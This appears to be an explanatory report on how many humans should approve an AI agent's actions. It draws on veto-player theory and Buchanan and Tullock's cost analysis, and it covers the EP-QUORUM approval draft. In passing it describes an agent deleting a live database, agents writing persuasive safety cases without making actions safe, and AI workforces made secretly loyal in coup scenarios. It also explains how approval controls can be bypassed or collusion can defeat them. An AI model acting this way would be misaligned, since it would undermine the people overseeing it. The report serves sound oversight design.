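# Decisiveness and resoluteness in setting how many humans must approve an AI action

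## What does an organisation choose when it sets an approval rule for AI actions?

An approval rule sets which of an AI system's actions need human permission, how many people must give it, and who may give it. Organisations need such rules because they now give work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by acting on other systems. An agent can edit files, run commands, send messages, make payments or change network settings. Some of these actions cause harm, which is sometimes permanent.

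An approver is a person whose yes counts towards permission for a proposed action. The pool is everyone entitled to approve a given kind of action, and n is the number of people in it. Under a k-of-n rule, an action may go ahead once any k people in the pool approve it, and k is called the threshold. A 2-of-3 rule, for example, requires approval from any two of three people. Raising the threshold makes the organisation slower to act, but it also means that more people must approve a bad action, or a proposal to drop a standing commitment, before it can go ahead.

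### Why people approve only some actions

Agents act faster than people can read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026, 15 of which ask a person for approval while they work. One request to reorganise the login code can set off dozens of prompts, because the agent may ask again for every file it writes and every command it runs.

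According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), approval prompts left developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of the requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But people do tire of reading too many requests, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI also weakens the skills an overseer needs. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking by default on several of its plans. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous, and the agent resumes asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes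 to live systems.

Approving every step becomes harder when agents work for hours or several run at once. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who keeps three or four sessions open in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The same engineer still checks by hand before the agent sends a code review to a colleague, and an engineer at the software firm Gusto verifies every step when an agent touches live infrastructure. These accounts come from a vendor and describe satisfied customers, so they are decent evidence of which actions such users choose to check but poor evidence of how well those choices work.

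An organisation cannot approve every action in chains of that length. It can instead require human decisions at fixed points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is, and relax the requirement as an agent builds a record of reliability. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common way to build this, called an approval gate. The software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The designer draws up the lists by asking, for each kind of action, whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

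A sorting step of this kind determines which actions reach a human, but not how many humans must approve them. In most current products this question hardly arises, because the person who gave the agent its task also answers its prompts, which amounts to a 1-of-1 rule. In a firm where agents do most of the work, an action may have no such person to approve it, or it may affect far more people than the one answering the prompts, so the firm has to write a rule.

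### The parts of a rule

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), a specification from September 2026, shows what a fuller rule contains. It sets out how software can check that several people have approved an agent's action before the action runs. The specification is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual submission from one company, EMILIA Protocol, has no standing as a standard, and expires on 10 March 2027. It is still useful because a computer has to apply the rule, so the draft must settle details that a written office policy can leave vague.

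An agent first proposes one exact action, and the software computes a hash of it, a short string that changes if any detail of the action changes. Each approver signs that string with a key on their own device. Approval to delete one folder therefore cannot be used to delete another, and an agent cannot collect approvals for a mild action and then swap in a harsher one. Whoever started the request may not approve it, and a complete set of approvals works only once.

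The pool is a list of named people and their roles. The draft's sample policy lists a programme officer, an authorising official and an inspector general. The software rejects even a genuine signature from anyone not on the list. It also requires each approval to come from a different person and a different key. The key check catches someone who has registered one device under two names, but someone who enrolled twice with two devices would still pass. Schrock leaves that problem to whoever keeps the directory of approvers.

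The organisation also chooses a threshold, the number of approvals an action needs. The sample policy requires all three approvals, while one of the draft's test cases accepts any two of three. Under any k-of-n rule, k people can let an action through, and n − k + 1 people can stop it by withholding approval. A 2-of-3 rule therefore takes two people to permit an action and two to stop it, while a 3-of-3 rule takes three to permit it and one to stop it, so a single approver who is away can block it.

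Pool size matters as much as the threshold, and a larger pool makes approval easier if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a firm requires two approvals and enlarges the pool from three people to ten. The number of pairs who could permit an action rises from three to 45, and the number of people who must withhold approval to stop it rises from two to nine. An agent that can send its request to all ten needs only the two most willing. The larger pool helps the firm find someone awake at 3 a.m., but it also makes a lenient approver easier to find.

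An organisation also chooses what happens when an approver refuses, as opposed to not responding. In EP-QUORUM a refusal is a signed record, and the approver who gave it cannot later change it to an approval. But none of the draft's checks on the finished set tests whether someone else in the pool refused. Under 2-of-3, two people could meet the count even though the third had signed a refusal, and Schrock leaves the organisation to decide how much weight that refusal carries. An organisation that wants a single refusal to block a proposal has to write that into its rule. The rule would then be stricter than "2-of-3" suggests, because two approvals would not be enough if the third person refused.

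The draft's threshold mode accepts approvals simultaneously or in any sequence. Its ordered mode requires the first signature to come from the first person on the list, the second from the second, and so on. An ordered 2-of-3 policy therefore requires the first two people listed, rather than any two. A fixed order lets later approvers see what earlier ones decided, and the draft recommends showing them those decisions. It also takes longer, since each person waits for the one before, and probably makes approvers somewhat less independent, since a senior colleague's approval is hard to ignore. The signing order is also hard to prove. Earlier versions of the draft linked the approvals in a way that let people sign in reverse and present the result as if they had signed in sequence. The September version offers a stricter option in which each approver signs over the completed signature of the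 one before.

A time window limits how far apart the approvals may fall. The default is 900 seconds (15 minutes), counted from the first signature rather than from the request. If an agent asks at 9:00 and the first approver signs at 11:00, the others have until 11:15. The organisation therefore needs a separate deadline for the request as a whole. The window is meant to leave an attacker who sees one approval little time to steal or coerce the next. It also means that all the required approvers must be reachable within the same 15 minutes, which a firm spread over several time zones cannot assume.

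Last, the rule must set the status quo, meaning what happens if the required approvals do not arrive. In EP-QUORUM the action does not run. One approval out of a required two gives no partial authority, and any failed check, such as an unreadable signature or a malformed policy, also blocks the action. Schrock regards refusal as the only safe default. This is sensible for a gate that guards dangerous actions, but it assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which is not always true. An organisation could instead pass an unanswered request to another approver, or let the action proceed after a set time unless someone objects.

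No version of these settings defends against everything. If enough approvers collude to meet the threshold, or someone coerces them, the action still passes every check. According to the draft, extra approvers who sign without reading can do harm because each feels less responsible, and quorums should be used only for rare actions with serious consequences.

### What the organisation trades

An approval rule can fail by letting a harmful action go ahead (a wrong approval) or by blocking a beneficial one (a wrong refusal). An approval that comes too late to be useful does much the same damage as a wrong refusal. Requiring more people to approve generally makes wrong approvals rarer and wrong refusals more common. Political science and economics each have a pair of terms for the two sides of this trade-off.

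Decisiveness is an institution's ability to make and carry out a decision, and resoluteness is its ability to keep to it. The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins developed these concepts in *Political Structure and Economic Policy* (2000), a study of why some democracies cannot make decisions and others cannot keep to them. *Political Institutions and the Determinants of Public Policy*, Haggard and McCubbins's introduction to the same volume, presents the two as a trade-off, since a government that can change policy easily will find it hard to assure anyone that a policy will last. A firm faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. If one manager alone can approve a change to how AI agents treat customer data, the firm can adapt quickly, but customers have less reason to trust its promise about that data.

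In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members' agreement a person would want a group to need before it acts. They distinguished external cost, which a person expects to bear from decisions others make without that person's consent, from decision cost, which is the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach the required agreement. For the head of a firm's archive, the external cost of a 2-of-3 rule includes the chance that two colleagues will agree to delete something she needs. Her share of the decision cost is the hours she spends reading requests and arguing about them.

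### Four actions in one firm

How these drawbacks compare depends on the action. This report uses four test cases throughout, all proposals from AI agents at one imaginary firm. The agents answer customers, write and release software, monitor the network and manage the archive.

| Proposed action | Cost of a wrong approval | Cost of refusal or delay when the action is right | Can the firm undo it? |
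|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a customer a $40 refund | At most $40 | An annoyed customer | Hardly worth trying |
| Release a new version of the firm's software | Faults for users until the firm restores the old version | Users wait for an improvement | Yes, quickly |
| Cut off part of the network during a suspected attack | Staff and customers in that part lose service | An attacker may spread further every minute | Yes, but the lost hours stay lost |
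| Delete the only copy of valuable records | Permanent loss | The firm goes on paying for storage | No |

An action is reversible if somebody can undo its effects later with little effort and expense compared with the harm it could do. The software release is reversible if restoring the old version undoes its effects, but a faulty release that has corrupted data or emailed every customer is only partly reversible. The refund is not reversible in this sense, since chasing a customer for $40 may cost more than $40, but it needs little protection because the possible loss is so small. Reversibility and size of harm are separate questions, so the approval gate described above includes both. Some practical scales merge them. Anthropic graded its coding agent's actions on a single scale from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company.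 Such a scale works well at its two ends but has no obvious place for a small loss that nobody can recover.

In their network example, Huang and Zhou work through a design for a telecoms operations centre that has five minutes to deal with each alert. The agent repairs low-priority faults alone and must pass serious ones to people. EP-QUORUM's default window would not suit this centre. It lets a second approval arrive up to 15 minutes after the first, three times the centre's limit, and if the second never comes, the default is to leave the suspected attacker connected.

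Deleting the records is the reverse case, because waiting a week does almost no harm and a mistake is permanent. In a similar case in July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues report that the cause was a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. Even a 3-of-3 rule protects records only if the agent cannot delete them without approval.

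## Does a rule that makes action easy make commitment weak?

Cox and McCubbins thought that a rule that makes action easy also makes commitment weak. In their theory, decisiveness and resoluteness both depend on how many people or bodies can block a proposal and on how much they disagree. They wrote about countries, and their theory fits a firm's standing policies fairly well but fits single acts, such as paying a refund, rather badly. Evidence from countries also suggests that the trade-off holds only in some places.

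### Who can block a change, and whether they want to

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A president who must sign every law is a veto player, and so is a chamber of parliament, which agrees by majority vote. An approver is a veto player only if the action cannot go ahead without that person's approval, so all three approvers are veto players under a 3-of-3 rule and none of them is under a 2-of-3 rule.

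Haggard and McCubbins distinguish separation of power, in which different parts of a government can veto policy, from separation of purpose, in which those parts have different goals. They take the idea of separate purposes from James Madison, who argued that each branch "should have a will of its own" and should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. Their 2000 classification shows that a country can have either separation without the other.

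| | Unified power | Separated power |
|---|---|---|
| **Unified purpose** | United Kingdom | Mexico, Taiwan |
| **Separated purpose** | Japan, Czech Republic | United States, Argentina, Poland, Chile |

Japan had no formal separation of power, but its dominant party was divided. Mexico and Taiwan had separate institutions that worked towards a common goal.

Cox and McCubbins combine the two separations in the effective number of vetoes, which reflects both how many actors can block a change and how far their interests conflict. Haggard and McCubbins write that this number may be close to one when institutions share a goal and win or lose together, however many of them hold a formal veto, and may be close to the full count of formal vetoes when each institution's fortunes are independent of the others'.

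The same is true of approvers. Suppose a firm has a 3-of-3 rule for software releases, and all three approvers report to the head of sales and earn a bonus for shipping early. The firm has three signatures and little more than one effective veto. A security officer, a lawyer and a head of customer support would come closer to three. (Approvers with different interests may still make the same mistakes, which is a separate problem that a later section takes up.)

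An example in the style of Tsebelis's theory shows why disagreement among approvers matters so much. Suppose a firm's agents keep customer data for six months, and every approver must agree to any change. Each approver accepts a change only if it moves the period closer to the one they favour. An approver who favours two months accepts any period shorter than six. One who favours five months accepts only periods between four and six, so only those changes can pass. A third who favours four months accepts anything between two and six, so adding a third veto has no effect. But if an approver who favours eight months joins, no change can pass, because she accepts only periods longer than six.

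Most k-of-n rules don't name anyone whose approval is required, but someone's approval usually turns out to be necessary. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2025) describes how this works in the US Senate, where ending debate on major legislation takes 60 of 100 votes. If senators are ordered from most to least liberal, a bill that moves policy to the left needs the vote of roughly the 60th senator, and one that moves it to the right needs roughly the 41st. Similarly, a 2-of-3 or 2-of-10 rule depends on the second most willing approver, and the strictest person in the pool has no influence.

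### The two trade-offs

As the number of effective vetoes in a country rises, it becomes harder to change any policy, whether it works or has failed. Haggard and McCubbins think the trade-off between decisiveness and resoluteness is apparent from the definitions of the two words. A country at the resolute extreme cannot deal with pressing problems, while one at the decisive extreme changes its policies so often that nobody can plan around them.

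Cox and McCubbins add a second trade-off, between policies that serve the public and policies that serve particular groups. Anyone who holds a veto can ask for something in return for not using it. When many actors hold effective vetoes, even a broad reform tends to come with local projects, subsidies and tax relief for those whose consent it needs. *Political Structure and Economic Policy* treats excessive interest-group influence as one of the two main ways democracies fail, alongside indecision.

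They do not think such payments are always wasteful. Reaching agreement among many veto players is hard, and favours may be the cheapest way to get it. Some favours are also useful in themselves, such as a port that the country needs, which has to be built in somebody's district.

### Countries that manage both

The first trade-off is hard to dispute if decisiveness means only that policy changes often and resoluteness means that it seldom does. But people usually want policy to change when circumstances call for it and to stay the same otherwise. Scartascini, Stein and Tommasi (2008), in *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability*, argue that a country can achieve both if its politicians deal with each other repeatedly and learn to cooperate.

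In the model, several parties divide a budget every year. Each year one party, determined by chance, has the greatest need, and every party benefits somewhat if that party gets the whole budget. Some of the parties negotiate that year's division. One of them proposes a division, and the other negotiators must all agree. If any of them refuses, every party gets nothing.

If the parties care only about the present year, the proposer keeps almost all the money. The others accept a token amount because refusing would leave them with less. Policy then changes whenever the proposer changes, and never responds to need.

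Parties that expect to meet again can do better. Suppose they agree always to fund the neediest, and cooperation ends for good if the table ever accepts a different division. A proposer who wants to grab the budget must now compensate each of the others at the table for the cooperation they will lose. Let m be the number of parties and v the number at the table. Let α be each party's benefit when the money goes where it is most needed, as a share of the budget (less than 1), and let δ be the weight a party gives to next year relative to this one. Cooperation can last if

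v × α × (δ / (1 − δ)) × ((m − 1) / m) ≥ 1 − α.

The right-hand side is what a proposer gains this year by taking the whole budget instead of sharing the common benefit. The left-hand side is the future loss to everyone at the table, which grows with v. With five parties and α = 0.5, two parties at the table can sustain cooperation if they value next year at least 38% as much as this year. With four at the table, 24% is enough. In this model, extra vetoes help a country adapt because they increase the future loss from a selfish change.

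Scartascini and colleagues offer the model as an example. It depends on the parties dealing with each other repeatedly, seeing what happened and never forgiving a breach. Three department heads who approve requests together every week meet those conditions better than strangers drawn from a pool of 200.

They also compared 117 countries, using ratings of stability (such as whether new governments honour their predecessors' contracts) and adaptability (such as whether leaders replace measures that fail). After they allowed for income, region and legal tradition, the correlation between the two was 0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have been clearly negative if stable countries were always less adaptable. Countries with more veto players also tended to be more adaptable, though that link faded once they included an index of cooperation based on stable parties, stable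 cabinets and independent courts.

The trade-off did appear among the countries that scored lowest on that index. The correlation was −0.60 for the bottom 22 and +0.40 for the other 95. This result is fragile, because when Scartascini and colleagues split the countries at the median instead, the correlation in the less cooperative half was −0.02. Most of the data are also survey ratings, and a respondent who admires a government may rate it highly on everything, which would make stability and adaptability seem to go together. The figures are good evidence against a universal trade-off, but weaker evidence that cooperation removes it.

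Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, give the example of Chile, whose policies are both more credible than Argentina's and quicker to adjust to shocks. They also describe another way vetoes can help. People who expect to lose power have a reason to make their policies hard to change while they can. If more people must agree to a policy, each person is more likely to have a say later and has less need to lock policies in now. A manager who is about to lose her say over the firm's agents might likewise sign a five-year contract that her successors cannot escape.

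MacIntyre (2001), in *Institutions and Investors*, suggests that a country can have too few vetoes as well as too many. He proposes a U-shaped relationship between the number of veto players and the risk that policy poses to investors. The first few vetoes reduce the risk by restraining the executive, and further ones raise it by making policy rigid. He illustrates the curve with Thailand, the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. These four cases make the idea plausible but are too few to establish how many vetoes are best, and they are even weaker evidence for how many approvers a firm should have.

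The political scientists Gehlbach and Malesky, whose 2008 paper Scartascini and colleagues summarise, argue that more veto players need not make beneficial reform harder. They assume that veto players generally prefer efficient policies, while interest groups lobby or bribe them to choose inefficient ones. Presumably, winning over four veto players is harder for a group than winning over one. Cox and McCubbins also expect payments to veto players, but as a cost of passing a worthwhile policy. Both effects can operate at once, so the effect of an extra veto depends partly on whether good or bad proposals are more common.

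### What strict approvers do to proposals

The discussion so far takes the proposals as given. People who know that a strict approver will review their proposal may put more work into it, or may not make one at all. Hirsch and Shotts study this choice in a model with two rival developers, one on each side of an issue. Each can draft a policy and work to improve its quality, which everybody values. Improving quality takes more effort than it is worth to a developer, so she does it only to win support. A decision-maker in the centre then picks a policy, and a veto player on either side can block it.

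Very moderate veto players are bad for the decision-maker. They are easy to satisfy, and they limit how far policy can move, which gives both developers less reason to compete. Very extreme ones are also bad, because satisfying them takes so much work that nobody drafts anything. The decision-maker can be better off with somewhat extreme veto players than with none, but only if the status quo is far from the centre. The developer who dislikes the status quo then wants change badly enough to develop a policy that even an opposing veto player will accept.

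Whether drafting can stop altogether depends on the cost of quality and on how far the veto players are from the centre. If quality costs a developer three times what it is worth to her, deadlock becomes possible once the veto players are half as far from the centre as the developers are. If it costs 2.25 times what it is worth, deadlock becomes possible only once they are four-fifths as far out.

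Suppose the agents that manage the imaginary firm's archive want to delete old records because storage is expensive, and the head of the archive must agree. If she approves every plan, they have no reason to improve theirs. If she approves only careful plans, they may let historians choose what to keep and copy those records first. If she rejects every plan, they have no reason to propose one, and the firm keeps paying for storage.

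If AI agents can improve a proposal with little effort, a firm may be able to use stricter approvers before proposals stop coming. But the model assumes that everyone can see how good a proposal is. In practice, an agent may find it easier to write a convincing safety case than to make the action safe, and a strict approver who cannot tell the difference will get longer safety cases without safer actions. Hirsch and Shotts compare their results with the Senate's history since the 1970s and find a broad fit, though many other things changed in the Senate over those years.

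### Standing policies and single acts

The theory of vetoes is about policies that stay in force until somebody changes them. Some of a firm's decisions about its agents are like this, such as how long they may keep customer data or whether they may contact the press, and the theory applies to these without much trouble. If the firm wants customers to believe that it will not extend a six-month limit on keeping their data, it can require several people with different interests to agree to any extension.

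A firm may also have ways around the trade-off that governments lack. Haggard and McCubbins note that a decisive government needs some other way to show that its policies will last. Scartascini and colleagues point out that courts can enforce private contracts, at least to some extent, but often nobody can enforce a bargain between politicians. A firm could therefore let one manager change its data policy quickly and still promise existing customers, in their contracts, that the old limit will still apply to their data.

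Single acts fit less well. Once the firm has paid a customer $40, no policy remains for it to keep or abandon. Deleting the only copy of valuable records fits worse still. Under a 1-of-1 rule the deletion is as easy to approve as anything can be, and its effect is permanent. The trade-off between decisiveness and resoluteness assumes that whoever can make a decision can also reverse it, and here nobody can. (Where reversal is possible, it need not take the same number of people, as a later section discusses.)

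Refusals also have different effects. When a parliament rejects a bill, the old law usually continues. But when approvers refuse to cut off part of the network during an attack, the intruder keeps changing the situation, and being resolute about policy does not help.

Single acts can still undermine a standing policy. Suppose the firm has promised to keep all records for seven years, and all three approvers must agree to change that policy. If one manager can approve individual deletions alone, she can delete the whole archive record by record without changing the policy. The promise is then only as secure as the 1-of-1 rule for deletions.

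The same applies to changing the approval rule. Under the Senate's standing rules, ending debate on a rule change takes two-thirds of the votes. As Hirsch and Shotts recount, a simple majority nevertheless used a procedural manoeuvre to stop senators from filibustering Supreme Court nominees, which means blocking a vote through unlimited debate. Similarly, an administrator in a firm might be able to edit the list of approvers or move deletion to the list of low-risk actions. Anyone who knows that administrator then needs only one person's agreement, even under a 3-of-3 rule.

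### Fewer employees, fewer people who can refuse

The count of vetoes so far includes only official approvers, but in an ordinary firm many other people can block or delay an action. A director may have sole authority to order a payment or a deletion, but an accountant has to make the payment and an engineer has to run the deletion. Either can ask questions, stall, refuse or tell someone outside the firm. When AI agents do this work, those informal vetoes disappear unless the agents refuse. A 1-of-1 rule therefore gives the approver much more power in a firm staffed by agents than in one staffed by people.

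Even timid employees together provide a considerable check on a plan that needs many of them. Suppose that carrying out a clearly improper order takes ten employees, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If obedient AI agents replace all ten, that chance is zero. The 65% is only a rough illustration, because real employees influence each other.

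Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply this reasoning to governments, armies and AI companies. They argue that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, but that AI systems that surpass human experts could replace these people and obey a single leader. An executive at an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to that executive, and no other human would need to know.

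Several of their recommendations are approval rules. Large groups of autonomous weapons could be required to act only on orders that several people have approved, with more approvals for larger changes in strategic objectives and perhaps a court able to veto unlawful orders. AI systems could refuse to help with AI research that has both legitimate and dangerous uses until several named people sign off, with more signatures for projects that need a lot of computing power. Companies could require more than one person's permission before anyone uses a model that lacks the usual safeguards. If a country merged its leading AI projects into one, the most serious decisions could need approval from several senior officials or even the legislature.

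Davidson and colleagues do not say how many people "several" should be, and they say they are unsure which rules would work best. Their case rests on scenarios and the history of coups, since nobody has yet tested such rules against a leader with a fully automated workforce. They acknowledge that a second reviewer may not stop malicious code, because two people can conspire to write and approve it. They also acknowledge that a powerful leader might remove the safeguards, which will be easier if the safeguards slow everyone's work. They therefore want other protections as well, including outside audits, logs that people review later, and different human teams in charge of different stages of AI development even after AI can do all the work.

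A 3-of-3 rule may also barely restrain a chief executive who appoints the three approvers, sets their pay and can dismiss them, because the effective number of vetoes may then be far below three. Madison's advice about appointments applies here. Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest that the legislature could be required to approve appointments to, and removals from, the top posts in a national AI project. A firm might have its board appoint one approver, or give one a fixed term.

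Approval rules also restrain only people who need approval to act. Haggard and McCubbins cite Matthew Shugart and Haggard's distinction between a president's reactive powers, such as the veto, and proactive powers, such as rule by decree. Reactive powers make a government more resolute, while proactive powers make it more decisive. An approver who can only say yes or no has a reactive power. An executive who can give agents orders without approval has a proactive power, which adding approvers does not limit.

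### What an approver can charge for a yes

Requiring everyone's consent prevents one person from controlling the agents, but it lets each approver demand something in return for her approval. Suppose a change to the firm's software would save $90,000 a year and needs the consent of all three approvers. Any of them could block it until she gets an extra employee, an exemption for her own department or support for a plan she favours. Under a 2-of-3 rule she has much less bargaining power, because if she asks for too much, the other two can approve the change without her.

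How much an approver can get for her consent depends on the bargaining. In the one-year version of the model by Scartascini and colleagues, consent must be unanimous, but the veto players receive almost nothing because the proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and a refusal hurts everyone. An approver does better if she can make a counter-offer and loses nothing by waiting. The head of the archive is in that position if another department pays for the storage.

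Some of an approver's conditions benefit the whole firm, while others are private favours. If she insists on a copy of the most valuable records before a deletion, she makes the action safer for everyone, much as the stricter veto players do in Hirsch and Shotts's model. But the firm may just be paying her to do her job if her condition is a larger budget for her own team. The two kinds of condition can be hard to tell apart, since an approver who wants a favour will probably describe it as a safeguard.

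Someone who wants a harmful action approved needs the same number of approvals. Under 3-of-3 that person must bribe, deceive or pressure all three approvers, while under 2-of-3 the two easiest targets are enough. Raising the threshold therefore makes both useful and harmful proposals harder to get approved. For a $40 refund, the favours and delays could easily do more harm than any fraud they prevent would. For an order that would give one person control of all the firm's agents, it may be worth making consent very hard to get.

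## How do Buchanan and Tullock find the cheapest number of approvers?

Buchanan and Tullock add the external cost and the decision cost of requiring a given number of people to agree, then choose the number with the lowest total. External cost falls as more people must agree, because each person is less likely to suffer from a decision she opposed. Decision cost rises, because agreement takes more time and bargaining. The total is usually lowest at a number between one person and everyone, and that number varies with the kind of decision. Their method is useful for AI actions, but it has a serious gap because the people who approve an action are often not the people it could harm.

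### The two curves

The person in their theory chooses a rule before she knows which proposals will come up or whether she will gain from them. A department head who helps write the imaginary firm's approval rules is in roughly this position. Next year one agent will propose something that helps her department and hurts another, and a different agent will propose the reverse. She cannot tell which will happen more often, so she has reason to pick a rule that works well for department heads in general.

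External cost is highest when any one person can act for the group. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* gives the example of a town where any resident can order repairs to her own street and all the taxpayers share the bill. Each resident gets most of the benefit but pays only a small part of the cost, so the town repairs far too many streets. Giving the power to a single road commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less. By the same reasoning, a 1-of-20 rule is more dangerous than a 1-of-1 rule, though both need only one approval.

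The cost falls as the threshold rises, and it reaches zero when everyone must agree. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, explains that nobody agrees to a decision that harms her unless the others compensate her. If a factory's smoke does more damage than a filter would cost, the neighbours can pay the owners to install one and everybody gains. Under any weaker rule somebody can lose, and nobody knows who that will be when the group chooses its rule.

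If reaching agreement took no effort, everyone would therefore choose unanimity. Decision cost is the only reason Buchanan and Tullock give for accepting less. They count only the effort of agreeing with others, not the effort each person spends making up her own mind. For AI approvals, reading the request may take longer than discussing it, so a firm should count reading time too. It should also count the cost of waiting, which a later section works out.

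### A worked example

Suppose the firm has a pool of five department heads and estimates both costs for one kind of action, in thousands of dollars a year. The figures are invented. External cost stays just above zero even with five approvals, because some of the harm falls on customers, who are not in the pool.

| Approvals required (k) | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if external cost is 10 times as high | Total if decision cost is 3 times as high |
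|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 105 | 1,005 | 115 |
| 2 | 45 | 15 | 60 | 465 | 90 |
| 3 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 235 | 125 |
| 4 | 10 | 70 | 80 | 170 | 220 |
| 5 | 5 | 130 | 135 | 180 | 395 |

With the original figures, three approvals give the lowest total cost. The third approval reduces external cost by 25 and adds 20 to decision cost, while a fourth would reduce external cost by only 10 and add 35 to decision cost. If the action could do ten times as much harm, four approvals would give the lowest total, and if decision costs were three times as high, two would.

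The firm can manage with rough estimates because three approvals remain cheapest as long as external cost is between 0.8 and 3.5 times the original figure. Four are cheapest from 3.5 to 12 times, and all five only above 12 times. Choosing two approvals instead of three would be a minor mistake, costing an extra $5,000 a year, but choosing five would cost an extra $80,000.

Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should have different rules for different kinds of decisions. Where a decision could take away someone's property, they expect external cost to stay high until nearly everyone must agree, and people will accept a lot of bargaining for that protection. They expect a lower threshold for more ordinary business. The firm's $40 refunds and its only copies of valuable records therefore belong under different rules.

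They also find nothing special about a simple majority. The economist Dennis Mueller later argued that it should be treated differently because two groups can pass contradictory decisions when the threshold is below half. Under a 2-of-5 rule, two department heads could approve a change to the agents' settings and two others could approve changing it back. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, reply that this need not happen if the low threshold works in only one direction. For example, four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can agree to hear a case, but the other five cannot then cancel that decision.

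The firm can also use the total to decide whether agents should do the job at all. If having humans do the work would cost an extra $70,000 a year, using agents saves money with two or three approvals, where the total is $60,000 or $55,000, and loses money with one, four or five. If human work cost only $50,000 extra, agents would not be worth using at any threshold.

### Why the last approvals cost the most

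Decision cost climbs steeply near unanimity because, as the previous section explained, an approver can demand far more for her consent when the others cannot act without her. Together, the approvers may demand more than the proposal is worth. Suppose a software change would save the firm $100,000 and all five department heads must agree. If each insists on $25,000, the total is $125,000 and the change fails, although an equal split would have left all five better off. *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003) argues more generally that when bargaining has a cost, a unanimity rule can defeat a measure that every member favours in principle.

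The damage depends on how many people must agree and on whether the group has more members than that. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, chapter 8 of the same book, compares getting agreement from every member of a small group with getting it from the same number of people in a larger one. Agreement is easier to get in the larger group, because a stubborn person knows that the others can do without her. Some towns, for instance, let 20% of nearby property owners block a change in how a neighbour may use land. An owner who wants an unreasonable payment for her consent will probably settle for less, since she may not find enough neighbours to join her protest.

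A firm that needs three approvals can therefore weaken hold-outs by accepting approvals from any three of five people, instead of asking only three. But an action can then go ahead even if two of the five object.

*Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2024) shows why people hold out even when they would gain from agreeing. In the model, one person proposes a reform and offers two others a share of the benefit, without knowing how much each of them would lose from the reform. If her first offer fails, either the talks collapse or she makes one final offer.

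Suppose the reform produces $100,000 to share, and each of the other two people is equally likely to need $10,000 or $40,000 to be no worse off. If the first offer fails, there is a 50% chance that talks continue. When both people must agree, someone who needs only $10,000 can refuse the first offer to seem to need $40,000 and get a better second offer. The proposer's best first offer is $40,000 to one person and $17,500 to the other, who accepts only if her real loss is $10,000. The reform then fails for good 37.5% of the time, even though it could have made everyone better off.

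If only one responder has to agree, refusing is risky because the proposer can turn to the other. The proposer offers one responder $20,000, and that responder accepts even if the reform will cost her $40,000. If she refused, she would have an even chance of avoiding the reform and an even chance of it passing without her being paid. The weaker rule removes the delay because agreement is certain, but it brings back the external cost because the two responders may lose $60,000 between them.

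The weaker rule carries the greater risk of failure for a narrow range of values. Piazolo and Vanberg also assume that every reform is worth passing, so their model can show the harm from delay but not any benefit from blocking a bad proposal.

Bargaining can be productive. Parisi and Klick (2002) argue in *The Differential Calculus of Consent* that a stricter threshold discourages members of the winning side from leaving the work of compromise to each other. In their view, the group then finds larger gains, so the best threshold is closer to unanimity than Buchanan and Tullock thought.

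This matters more for a firm's policies than for its routine approvals, because a change to what the agents may do creates winners and losers who can bargain. Nobody bargains over a routine approval such as a $40 refund, so the decision cost of adding a fifth approver is mostly the time she takes to read the request and the risk that she is away.

### What it costs to do nothing

Unanimity protects people from actions they oppose, but they may still suffer because someone else refused to act. The political theorist Brian Barry raised this kind of objection in *Political Argument* (1965), and Rae developed it in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). Doing nothing is also a policy, so no rule can give everyone a veto over everything that others do to them. Rae points out that under unanimity a person may keep a twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child goes without food.

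Suppose all five department heads must agree before an agent can cut off part of the network during an attack. The head of sales refuses because her team would lose a day's orders, and the intruder goes on to damage the other four departments. The rule protects each head from a shutdown she opposes, but not from the harm done when another head blocks one. An intruder can also exploit the rule, because fooling or bribing one approver is enough to stay connected. Rae cites a similar warning by Alexander Hamilton about a country that needs to make peace while its ally wants the war to go on. The ally could use bribes and intrigue to prevent the peace, and Hamilton thought this would be much easier if peace needed two-thirds of the votes instead of a simple majority.

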